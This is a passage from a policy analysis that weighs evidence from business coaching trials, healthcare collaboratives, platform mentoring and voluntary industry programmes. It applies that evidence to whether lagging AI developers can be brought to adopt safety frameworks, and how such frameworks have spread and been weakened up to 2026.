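Coaching can change how firms work, and some of the changes last for years. But in the best trials, firms mostly learned practices that made them money, and their coaches were seldom direct rivals. None of these trials tested whether a leading firm can coach a competitor to adopt a safety practice that mainly protects other people.

Most of the evidence on chemicals, forestry and finance comes from firms that chose whether to join a programme. In these trials, researchers randomly chose which of the firms that wanted help would get it. The trials also make it easier to separate the effect of coaching from the other benefits of belonging to a club, such as a label that impresses customers.

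### Business groups in China

In 2013 the industry department of Nanchang, a city in south-east China, invited young firms to join business associations. For *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) studied 2,820 of the interested firms. They randomly chose 1,500, put them in groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 that there was no room. The managers in each group met every month for a year. They usually toured one member's firm and then spent hours discussing subjects such as hiring, borrowing and suppliers.

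During that year, sales at these firms rose 8.1% relative to the firms left out, and the gap was 10.3% a year later. Their management scores also improved, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. To check whether managers had simply learned to give better answers, the researchers also asked 739 workers how their firms assessed and rewarded staff, and found an improvement of about the same size.

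The city's certificate can't explain these gains, because firms outside the groups could get the same one by answering the surveys. Managers in the groups could earn it by attending at least ten of the twelve meetings.

Firms did better if the lottery gave them better peers. Cai and Szeidl used a firm's size as a rough measure of its quality, and found that having peers 10% larger raised a firm's sales by about 1%. Management scores also rose with peer size. However, larger firms may have better managers, more contacts or both, and the trial can't show which helped.

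The researchers tested whether managers would share information with competitors by telling some managers about two little-known offers. One was a government grant for firms, which a competitor could use to win customers. The other was a savings product for the manager's own money, which posed no such threat.

Having an informed member in the group made an uninformed manager 41 percentage points more likely to apply for the grant when the group had few competitors, but only about 20 points more likely when it had many. For the savings product, the increase was about 35 points in both kinds of group. Managers seem to have withheld information only when it might help a rival. Even so, firms in groups with more competitors did not gain significantly less overall, perhaps because similar firms give more useful advice.

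Some of the growth in sales came from new business contacts, which a safety programme isn't meant to provide. The researchers also arranged one-off meetings between managers from different groups. Managers found more business partners in their regular groups than at these meetings, and said they would trust regular members with more money. This suggests a single workshop is a poor substitute for a year of meetings.

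### Consultants in Colombia

Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, tested coaching by consultants on 159 Colombian makers of car parts. The consultants scored every firm on 141 management practices, such as keeping a master budget, and wrote it an improvement plan. The researchers then divided the firms by lot into three sets of 53:

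- The first set got 500 hours of individual consulting per firm, at a cost of $28,950 each.
- The second set got 408 hours of consulting in groups of three to eight firms, at about $10,500 each. The organisers tried not to put direct competitors together.
- The third set got nothing more.

Both kinds of consulting raised firms' practice scores by 8 to 10 percentage points, while firms that got no consulting scored 56% on average. Group consulting therefore improved practices about as much as the other kind, at roughly a third of the cost.

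Firms tended to improve the practices that the rest of their group was improving at the same time. They do not seem to have copied the best member, since they did not tend to improve most on practices that another member already did well. The researchers treat these findings as only suggestive because there were few groups, which they had not formed at random. Still, a shared assignment might matter more to a coaching cohort than an outstanding member does.

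The researchers also asked the consultants why firms had not already adopted 151 of the recommended practices. Most firms had heard of the practice but knew little about how to carry it out. In 58% of cases, the consultants thought that the owner wrongly believed the practice wouldn't pay. They blamed a lack of money or staff in only 6%. (Consultants may of course overrate the value of their own advice.)

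Firms in the groups were harder to check on, because most meetings took place away from the factory. The consultants asked managers to bring photographs of what they had changed, and visited each plant once a month. An AI programme could similarly ask developers to bring records of a test they had run.

The gains from group consulting lasted. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) uses official records to follow the same firms for up to ten years after they entered the programme. Firms assigned to group consulting had about 50% higher sales and profits than firms that got no consulting. By September 2024, 75% of the firms without consulting were still in business, and the survival rate was 13 percentage points higher among firms assigned to group consulting.

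The worst-managed firms may have gained the most. Among firms with the poorest management at the start, 92% of those in the group-consulting set survived, compared with 56% of those without consulting. This is encouraging for efforts to help lagging firms, but each figure probably covers only about a dozen firms, so a few closures could account for much of the gap.

The long-term effects of individual consulting were smaller and could have been due to chance. Group members may have benefited from staying in touch, which 54% of them were still doing a year later. But the sample was too small to show that group consulting raised sales and profits more than individual consulting did.

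### Mentors in Kenya

In a trial in Dandora, a poor district of Nairobi, successful business owners mentored newer ones. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2017), in *Mentors or Teachers?*, studied 372 women with young businesses, nearly all without employees. According to J-PAL's *Local Mentorship and Business Training to Increase Profits among Microenterprises in Kenya*, 124 got a mentor, 129 went to business classes and 119 got neither. All 372 received the same cash payment.

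Each mentor ran a successful business in the same trade as the woman they advised. The two met every week for a month at the mentor's business and talked about whatever they liked. Over the next year, the women with mentors earned about 20% more than those who got neither mentoring nor classes. The gain was largest between the fourth and seventh months and had disappeared by the twelfth. The classes, taught by university staff, had no significant effect on profits. They led more women to keep formal records, but J-PAL reports that this effect was gone after four months.

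Much of the mentors' advice seems to have been about where to buy stock cheaply. Women with mentors were 19 percentage points more likely to change suppliers, and their costs fell. But good suppliers in Dandora didn't stay good for long, so the advice soon went out of date. Even among the women without help, 62% switched suppliers within months.

After a year, 45% of the pairs were still meeting, and these women earned 55% more than those who had stopped. This gap is weaker evidence than the main result because the lottery did not decide which pairs kept meeting. Brooks and colleagues found no sign that women whose profits had already grown were more likely to continue, but other differences between the pairs could have contributed to the gap.

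Mentors ended nearly 70% of the pairings that stopped, and they had little reason to continue. The researchers had paid them about $10 each, and found no effect on mentors' profits when they compared owners who had only just qualified as mentors with owners who had narrowly missed out. An AI developer asked to lend its best testers would give up much more than a shopkeeper who talks with a mentee once a week. In a coaching programme that relies on goodwill, the coaches may therefore be the first to quit.

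| Trial | Who taught | Were they rivals? | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Szeidl | about ten managers, who taught one another | some were | sales up 8.1% | sales up 10.3% a year later |
| Iacovone and colleagues, group version | consultants | no | practices up 8 to 10 points | sales about 50% higher after up to a decade |
| Brooks and colleagues | a successful owner in the same trade | same trade, but they did not seem to see each other as rivals | profits up about 20% over a year | gain gone by the twelfth month |

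### Addiction clinics and hospitals

Health care is closer to AI safety in one respect, since many of the benefits of better practice go to patients rather than to the organisation that makes the change. Hospitals and clinics often form "quality improvement collaboratives", in which teams from several organisations work on the same problem and compare results.

In a large American trial called NIATx 200, researchers compared different ways of helping clinics that treat addiction. The clinics wanted to see new patients sooner, keep them in treatment and admit more of them. *Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions* describes how the researchers assigned 201 clinics in five states at random to one of four kinds of help, which lasted 18 months:

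- monthly group telephone calls (49 clinics)
- learning sessions, which were large meetings in person (54 clinics)
- individual coaching (50 clinics)
- all three (48 clinics)

NIATx coaching took little time. A coach spent a day at the clinic and then talked to the person in charge of the changes for an hour a month, according to *Adaptation of the Grasha Riechman Student Learning Style Survey*. *Systems consultation* describes how coaches helped staff walk through the clinic's procedures, draw flowcharts to find the delays, and try out changes. Many coaches had led similar projects in their own organisations, so this was fairly close to coaching by a better firm.

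A later reanalysis, *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research*, reports that waiting times at the coached clinics fell by about 4.9 days. They fell a little at clinics that attended learning sessions and rose slightly at clinics that only joined the calls, but chance could explain both changes. No kind of help significantly improved the share of patients who stayed until their fourth session. *Systems consultation* reports that coaching was the most cost-effective way to shorten waits and increase admissions.

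Every clinic in the trial got help, so some of the 4.9-day reduction might have happened without it. Also, a significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another don't establish a real difference between the two. But the results suggest that a group call is a weak way to spread practice. In Colombia, group meetings worked at least as well as individual help, but those firms got 408 hours of a consultant's time. The amount of attention may matter more than whether firms receive it in a group.

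The retention result may also be relevant to AI. A clinic can shorten its waiting list by changing how it books appointments, but keeping patients in treatment also depends on the patients. Similarly, it is probably easier for a coach to teach a developer to run a test than to build a model that passes it.

Most studies of collaboratives are much weaker than this trial. *Are quality improvement collaboratives effective?* (2018), a systematic review, found 220 studies, but only 64 had designs that met its standards. Ten of these were randomised trials. Another 24 compared organisations inside and outside a collaborative before and after it began, and the other 30 looked for a break in a trend over time.

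Most of the 64 studies reported an improvement in at least one of their main measures. That is an easy test to pass. A collaborative that has no effect and tracks five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of showing an "improvement" in at least one. Collaboratives may also be less likely to publish disappointing results.

An earlier review, *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives*, included 72 studies, of which only nine had a comparison group. Seven of the nine reported some effect, but only one of the two randomised trials did. Studies without a comparison group often report dramatic gains, but these may have occurred because some hospitals joined after an unusually bad year or because care was improving everywhere. In an editorial on this review, Lindenauer (2008) pointed out that collaboratives were among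 the most popular ways to improve care despite the limited evidence.

Better practice doesn't always measurably improve the outcomes that matter most. *Costs and economic evaluations of Quality Improvement Collaboratives in healthcare* describes a collaborative that reduced infections among very premature babies but made no significant difference to deaths. Other collaboratives clearly did benefit patients. For example, closer adherence to guidelines on Parkinson's disease led to fewer hip fractures and hospital admissions.

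On balance, collaboratives probably do some good on average. The better the study, the more modest the benefit tends to look.

### Mentoring for small internet platforms

Large technology companies already help smaller ones keep harmful material off their platforms. A file-hosting site with five employees may be storing terrorist videos and have no one who can recognise them or understand their language.

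Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. To join, a company must ban terrorist activity in its terms of service, have a way to receive and act on reports of it, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. Many small platforms don't meet these conditions when they apply. The forum has referred them for mentoring to Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation set up with United Nations support.

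The mentors review the platform's rules and how it enforces them, then advise it on what to change and how to write a transparency report. The platform has to make the changes itself. If it then becomes a member, it can use the forum's shared database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. When one company finds a video of an attack, it can add the fingerprint to the database, and another company can check new uploads against it without receiving the video. Each company decides what to do about a match.

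Two features of this arrangement might suit AI. A specialist organisation provides the mentoring, with some funding from the large companies, so a small platform doesn't have to open its systems to a larger competitor. The database also gives the platform a practical reason to finish the mentoring. But the conditions mostly concern policies and procedures, so a platform could meet them all and still be slow to remove terrorist videos.

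The Tech Coalition, which technology companies founded in 2006, does similar work on child sexual abuse. Its members share expertise and tools, and its Pathways programme offers free advice to smaller companies outside the coalition. American law requires platforms to report abuse images they know about, but not to look for any. A company that learns to search its uploads therefore does more than the law requires, and takes on the work of reviewing and reporting what it finds.

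Since 2023 the coalition has also run Lantern, through which companies share signs of abuse, such as the usernames of suspected offenders. Large and small firms can help each other this way. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

The organisations publish figures on members, shared fingerprints and removals, but there seems to be no controlled study of whether mentoring reduces harm. Removal counts are hard to interpret. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 abusive images and finds 100 of them. After mentoring, it hosts 800 and finds 400. The number it reports has quadrupled even though the number it hosts has fallen by a fifth. A platform that stopped looking would report no images, however many it hosted. And when a platform gets better at removing material, some of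 the people who post it will move to other platforms.

A fairer test would compare how long known material stays up on platforms that have had mentoring and on similar platforms still waiting for it. It would also need to look for the same material on other sites. Until someone does this, these programmes are useful as examples of how to organise help, but not as evidence that it works.

### Would the results carry over to AI?

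The three business trials measured success mainly by sales and profits. A Colombian owner who doubted the value of a master budget could try one and see the benefit in the accounts. Many AI safety measures bring no such financial benefit, and even after coaching they may cost more than they return, as in the invented example of the lagging developer.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far coaching alone would go for four practices, based on who benefits.

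| Practice | Who gains most | Would coaching alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that models don't take shortcuts in training | the developer | probably |
| Protecting a model from theft | the developer and the public | for the cheaper measures |
| Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon | the public | perhaps, if the coach provides the test |
| Delaying a launch after a bad result | the public | probably not |

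Hospitals have adopted practices that mainly help patients, which is a reason for some optimism about the lower rows. But doctors and nurses have professional duties to their patients, and hospitals answer to regulators and can be sued when care goes wrong. An AI engineer may care just as much about the public but has less backing to object when a manager wants to launch.

Leading AI developers are also closer rivals than most of the firms in these trials, so the Chinese result on the grant is a reason for caution. A programme could start with subjects with little commercial value, such as how to isolate a test network, or pay outside specialists to teach, as the internet companies did.

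The trials also provide little evidence about large companies. The Chinese firms had 36 employees on average and the Colombian ones 59, and many lacked basic knowledge of management. Large companies such as Meta and Alibaba can hire experts, so they would mainly want the leaders' unpublished experience, while a small start-up would probably gain more from basic instruction.

How long the gains last will depend on what the coach teaches. A collection of jailbreaks, like the Kenyan mentors' advice on suppliers, loses value as conditions change, in this case as models and attackers do. A routine for checking every training run, like a Colombian firm's budget, could remain useful for years. But firms can also abandon routines. Iacovone and colleagues cite a follow-up of a consulting trial in India, where firms had dropped half of the new practices after nine years, often because managers had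 left or directors had no time. AI companies also lose staff to one another, so a coach should train several people and return later to check that they still do the work.

All these firms had volunteered. In Nanchang, where more than 30,000 firms had started up in the previous few years, about 5,400 expressed interest. In Colombia, the group consulting was free, but a quarter of the firms assigned to it never started, partly because it began more than a year late. An AI developer whose leaders dismiss the risks would probably not sign up for coaching, and these trials can't show what would happen if a customer or a government pushed it to take part.

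## Does membership confer legitimacy without better performance?

Joining a voluntary programme can win firms lighter regulation and weaken support for stricter laws without a matching improvement in what the firms do. The best measurements come from the chemical industry, where much of the benefit went to firms outside the programme and some of it may have been deserved.

A peer programme works as intended when a firm gains acceptance by becoming safer. The concern is that membership may bring benefits whether or not the firm performs any better. Suppose, for example, that two chemical plants have the same equipment and accident record, but inspectors visit one of them half as often because its owner belongs to Responsible Care. In real comparisons, researchers cannot be this sure that membership is the reason, because the inspectors may have noticed something good about the plant that is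 missing from the data.

### Investors

Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care made investors less nervous about chemical companies. They looked at how other firms' share prices moved when one firm had an accident.

They searched newspapers for industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 possible cases. They dropped the Bhopal disaster and any cases that were irrelevant, poorly reported or harmless, or that coincided with other company news, which left 92. For each accident, they compared the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, 735 firms in all, with the prices they would have expected without the accident. The firm that had the accident lost about 1% of its value in five days. The table shows the average loss for other firms in the same branch of the industry.

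| Period | Loss to other firms after an average accident |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, after Responsible Care began | negligible |

We would expect this if Bhopal had made investors suspicious of the whole industry and Responsible Care had reassured them. Another possible explanation is that investors forgot about Bhopal, but Barnett and King found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The first two rows are based on limited data, since only about a fifth of the observations come from before 1990.

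Comparing members with non-members is more informative. Before 1990, an accident at a member of the chemical makers' association cost other firms 0.81 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. After Responsible Care began, it cost them about 0.27 points less. The shift remained after Barnett and King controlled for anything that affected all firms in a given year, such as a new law or a recession.

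The programme therefore seems to have limited the damage that members' accidents did to everyone else. But it did not protect members from other firms' accidents any better than it protected non-members, so a company could get the same protection without paying for membership.

Barnett and King considered whether the label would mark members as better firms. It could do so only if bad firms found joining too burdensome and a credible outsider checked the members. Responsible Care relied on self-assessment in those years, so investors had little reason to treat its members as safer.

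Communication may have reassured them instead. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and large firms helped small ones respond to accidents. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this explanation is a guess that fits the data.

The results don't show that the programme fooled anyone, either. Members did not cut pollution faster than other firms, but they may have had fewer accidents than they would have without it. If so, investors were right to worry less when an accident happened. The city manager had also learned facts about how the plant tested its products and monitored the air and water. He said the visit would not remove all scepticism, and that it was ludicrous to expect the industry to be safe all the time.

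### Safety inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces. Some visits follow an accident or a complaint, while others are planned in advance. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) asked whether Responsible Care members got easier treatment. They concentrated on planned inspections because these are the only kind not triggered by a plant's current performance. If members had fewer accidents, fewer visits after accidents would be a reward for safety, but better safety would not explain fewer planned visits as easily.

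Members got fewer planned inspections than other firms, and those inspections may have been more lenient. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, because other kinds of inspection continued. But planned inspections are more stringent than other kinds, so Li and Khanna conclude that members received significantly less regulatory attention.

Causation could also run the other way, since a company might join because it is inspected often. An earlier version of the study, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), addresses this with a "control function". This method first predicts which firms will join. The equation for inspections then includes the part of each firm's decision that the prediction did not explain. This removes the bias only if something in the first step affects joining but has no direct effect on inspections.

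It is uncertain whether members deserved the relief. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members had more serious accidents per plant than other firms, but members' plants were also larger and dirtier. An inspector with limited time might reasonably visit a plant whose owner has no safety department instead of one whose owner does. But membership in those years did not prove that the safety department did its job.

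Agencies can make such rewards explicit and attach conditions to them. According to Toffel and Short, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program exempts a workplace from routine inspections if it keeps up a comprehensive safety programme and a low injury rate. A participant whose injury rate rises should lose the exemption. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, complains in *OSHA Expands National Emphasis Program for Chemical Facility Process Safety Management* that the exemption covered sites where 18 workers in total had died since 2000. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked at these sites. But a low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, because a refinery can go years without even minor injuries before an explosion.

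The Environmental Protection Agency tried to rule out regulatory rewards for joining its 33/50 programme, under which companies volunteered to cut toxic releases. It promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", with no extra scrutiny for companies that stayed out and no relief for those that joined (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008). Its later Performance Track programme, by contrast, openly offered such rewards. A neutral programme avoids leniency towards bad firms, but it also gives all firms less reason to join.

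### Voters, activists and officials

Fewer inspections help one firm at a time, but a voluntary programme can do more for an industry if it persuades people that a new law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this for environmental rules in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

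Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, officials and activists less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The response of officials and activists is more striking, since one would expect them to know more than voters about the difference between a promise and a rule. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Experiments of this kind isolate cause and effect well, because the researchers decide what each participant learns, but they are less good at showing how long the effect lasts. An official who has just learned of a programme may be impressed, then change her mind after a year of bad news and complaints. In Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra says the firms want to signal that they are trying to solve the problem themselves, so that costly regulation looks unnecessary.

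Whether weakening support for a law is harmful depends on how likely the law was to pass and how much better it would have been than the programme. In the invented figures below, a law would cut some harm by 50 units, and a voluntary programme would cut it by 10 if no law passes. The programme also makes the law less likely to pass.

| | Chance of a law | Expected cut in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Law fairly likely, no programme | 40% | 20 |
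| Law fairly likely, with programme | 15% | 16 |
| Law unlikely, no programme | 10% | 5 |
| Law unlikely, with programme | 5% | 12 |

With the programme in the second row, there is a 15% chance of a cut of 50 and an 85% chance of a cut of 10, which comes to 7.5 + 8.5 = 16. The programme works exactly as promised and people are still worse off by 4 units. Where the law was unlikely anyway, the same programme leaves them 7 units better off. (A strict law also costs more to obey and enforce, which these figures ignore.)

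*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of the contest between firms, campaigners and a regulator, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A delay of a few years may be tolerable for a slow-moving problem, but much less so for a technology that changes every few months.

### Early and late joiners in the electricity industry

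A single programme can include firms that change a lot and firms that change nothing. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) found both among the members of Climate Challenge, an agreement between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

The industry had an obvious motive, because in 1993 President Clinton had promised to bring US emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emission limits. Under Climate Challenge, each utility chose its own target and reported on it every year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their targets or leaving. By 2000, the department had signed 124 agreements with utilities responsible for about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions.

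Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 132 utilities, some in the programme and some not, from 1995 to 2000. They counted utilities as early joiners if they enrolled at the official ceremony in March 1995, which Vice-President Al Gore attended, and as late joiners if they enrolled afterwards. The early joiners had helped to design the programme.

Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than utilities that stayed out, but late joiners did not, and participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. The overall average therefore hides the early joiners' cuts, while looking only at a few founding members would make the programme seem more effective than it was.

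Early and late joiners had different reasons to sign. Early joiners were more visible, faced more political pressure in their states, and had closer ties to the trade association. Many had already begun to cut emissions and hoped to get credit for it if the government later introduced limits. Late joiners had invested significantly less in environmental improvements. By the time they signed, well-known companies were already members, and anyone who joined would share some of the respect those companies had earned.

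The programme may not have caused the early joiners' cuts. They had started cutting before it existed, they expected a financial reward, and their states might have forced them to act anyway. Selection could also explain the similar gap between early and late signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment. Whatever the cause, a programme's founders are a poor guide to its later members, so anyone judging it should report results by date of entry.

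### Is legitimacy a price worth paying?

Defenders of voluntary programmes can accept most of this evidence and still think the programmes worthwhile. Andrew King's own research found little improvement among Responsible Care's members, yet in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* he argues that such programmes will have to be part of the solution to world problems despite their flaws. "Firms can regulate where nations cannot," he says, because they span the globe and often have more money than governments.

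One defence of giving members a good name is that it gives weak firms a reason to join. A programme that offered members nothing would attract only firms that were already careful. Climate Challenge shows that a good name does attract weak firms, since utilities that had done little joined, but also that it isn't enough. Nothing happened to those utilities after they signed, and they carried on much as before.

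The Principles for Responsible Investment had more success with its laggards once it threatened to remove them, though its requirements were mostly paperwork. This gives some support to recruiting firms on easy terms and tightening the terms later. Barnett and King suspect that weak enforcement may be necessary to attract members, while the appearance of enforcement may be essential to keep outsiders' trust. The concern is a programme that attracts members with weak enforcement, keeps outsiders' trust by appearing to enforce its rules, and never tightens its terms.

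Another defence is that critics can hold a firm to a public promise, as happened with Responsible Care. Barnett and King report that the programme's leadership changed partly because several articles suggested that members had not reduced their pollution, and that some members then faced discipline for lax behaviour. The articles were damaging because the industry had publicly promised to do better. But researchers could check that promise only because federal law required plants to report their emissions. The compulsory audits that followed also made no detectable difference.

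Critics can also confer legitimacy on members by using membership as a test of good behaviour, which presses firms to join rather than to improve. Nine months after the Climate Challenge ceremony, a non-profit group, the Council on Economic Priorities, put the utility Virginia Power on its list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined the programme. A utility in that position could remove part of the criticism by signing an agreement with a target it chose itself.

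The most hopeful defence of voluntary codes is that they turn into law. Firms try out a practice, legislators see that it is affordable, and lagging firms then have to adopt it. In the chemical industry, Responsible Care's codes may have shown regulators what was feasible, since government rules eventually covered most of the activities in them. But the Bhopal disaster may have produced both the codes and the laws, and the laws might have come sooner without the codes.

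Climate Challenge was meant to have the opposite effect. In April 1996, a year after it began, Tom Kuhn, president of the utilities' trade association, said the industry had "demonstrated" the value of a voluntary approach and would keep opposing government mandates. The Department of Energy also said an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation. Kuhn spoke long before anyone could know whether participants would cut emissions more than other utilities, and over the whole programme they did not. German industry struck a more open bargain in 1995, when it promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005 and the government signalled it would hold off on an energy tax. Under a deal like that, the government can at least check emissions against the target and revive the tax if the industry misses it.

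In 2025 California turned a voluntary AI code into law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as signatories of the Seoul commitments had already promised to do. A voluntary promise can therefore be a step towards a law, but that seems to depend less on the promise than on whether legislators still want a law once companies have made it.

### The dispute over AI self-regulation in 2026

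The argument over AI differs from the one over Climate Challenge because several of the companies planning a voluntary body have also asked for public oversight. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most advanced AI on 22 September 2026, and that Sam Altman, speaking at the UN Security Council the next day, promised a slowdown at OpenAI and asked for common standards within and between countries. Stan adds that news then emerged that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority without the federal oversight they had first wanted.

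The White House, more than these three companies, replaced a rule with voluntary standards when its draft order stalled and it told them to agree among themselves. For Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who had opposed new rules, the White House accord looks more like what Kuhn wanted from Climate Challenge. Its text can support either side, since it leaves open the possibility that turning its steps into law may one day make sense.

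A developer also risks little by asking for regulation when none is likely to pass. Its response to a particular bill that would cost it money is better evidence of what it wants, including whether it cites its memberships as a reason for legislators to vote against the bill.

Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam. Gates's objection applies to a voluntary body that replaces regulation. It is much weaker against one that works alongside a regulator, as the nuclear industry's does. Aidan Gomez of Cohere complained of a cartel. He and Gates could both be right about the same body, since rules too weak to protect the public may still be expensive for a small competitor.

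The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest a further problem for any programme meant to help laggards. If voluntary action reduces demand for law most when the whole industry takes part, each weak developer that joins makes the programme more reassuring, whether or not that developer improves. The White House accord includes xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave an F for safety. Including xAI makes the accord more useful for changing the company's practice, but it also strengthens the argument that Congress can wait, and does so as soon as xAI signs, before any improvement.

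A programme could instead coach a developer before giving it a label. Small internet platforms can already get mentoring from Tech Against Terrorism before they qualify to join the large companies' forum. An AI developer might train for a year without being named, and could advertise its membership only after an outside tester had confirmed that it ran the required tests properly. Some laggards would lose interest without the immediate publicity, probably those that would have gained the most from it and benefited least from the coaching.

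Researchers could also test how much the accord reassures voters. They could tell one group that six AI companies have signed a safety agreement, tell a second group this and that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and tell a third group nothing. If support for regulation were much lower in the first group than in the other two, the accord would be reducing support mainly among people who did not know that no means of enforcement had been announced.

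## Have safety practices spread among AI developers, and can a programme's effect be measured?

The number of AI developers with a published safety framework has grown from one to twelve since 2023, but most of the later frameworks promise less than the early ones, and several leading developers have since loosened theirs. Most of the growth came before any law required a framework, in the run-up to a deadline that companies had agreed with governments. Testing whether a coaching programme could do better would require a controlled trial, probably with more lagging firms than are likely to volunteer.

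### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more signed later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to say at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

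The deadline seems to have prompted many of them to publish frameworks. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three developers. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve developers with frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. The count was the same that December.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that did not: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework that covers only AI running on its devices.

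Publishing a document did not always fulfil the promise. A watchdog group judged that most of the original signatories had not kept every part of it, according to a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group's examples included Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not.

None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework on METR's list, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. Chinese developers answer mainly to the state, and a national standards committee has its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026 according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did credit Z.ai with some safety research, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave. Z.ai's chief executive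 also signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which no leader of the other eight companies in the index did. But the reviewers thought leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

### How complete the later frameworks are

The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks each framework for nine elements. This table shows how many of them each developer's framework contains.

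| Developer | Elements present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 | none |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | 9 | none |
| Amazon | 8 | when to halt development |
| Magic | 7 | when to halt deployment; bringing out a model's full abilities in tests |
| xAI | 6 | when to halt development; full abilities; how often to test |
| Naver | 5 | capability thresholds; protection against theft; when to halt development; full abilities |
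| NVIDIA | 5 | capability thresholds; when to halt deployment; full abilities; how often to test |
| Cohere | 4 | capability thresholds; when to halt development or deployment; full abilities; how often to test |

All twelve frameworks mention safeguards for released models, accountability, and how the company will update the policy. The least common element is a plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, which only seven include. Bringing out those abilities takes skill, so it is a good thing for a coach to teach.

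The nine elements have spread further among developers than substantive commitments have. A framework can contain all nine and still commit the company to very little. Microsoft's contains them all but scored only 18% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. The first three developers averaged 29% in that assessment, and the nine later ones averaged 16%.

Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five developers with the most capable models. For example, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and G42 has a management committee for AI risk. Leading developers could learn from these provisions, although firms with weaker models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

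### Leaders that weakened their own policies

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length, and contrast this with two earlier revisions that came without clear reasons:

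- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. Its September 2025 version says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. The August version says it "may" do so.

Some loosening may be sensible, since the first thresholds were partly guesswork. Google DeepMind's revision also covered new risks, such as models that manipulate people. But when a company doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or weakening its safety commitments.

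Clauses that let a developer adjust its safeguards in light of its competitors' have spread among the leading firms. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that its own models would then add little to the total risk. The next version of Google DeepMind's policy also allowed it to weigh risk relative to competitors, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar room for adjustment in OpenAI's policy. There is a case for such clauses, because a developer that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one firm's lower standard allows the rest to lower theirs. A programme that teaches lagging firms to do what the leaders do would spread these clauses too.

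### The 2023 White House commitments

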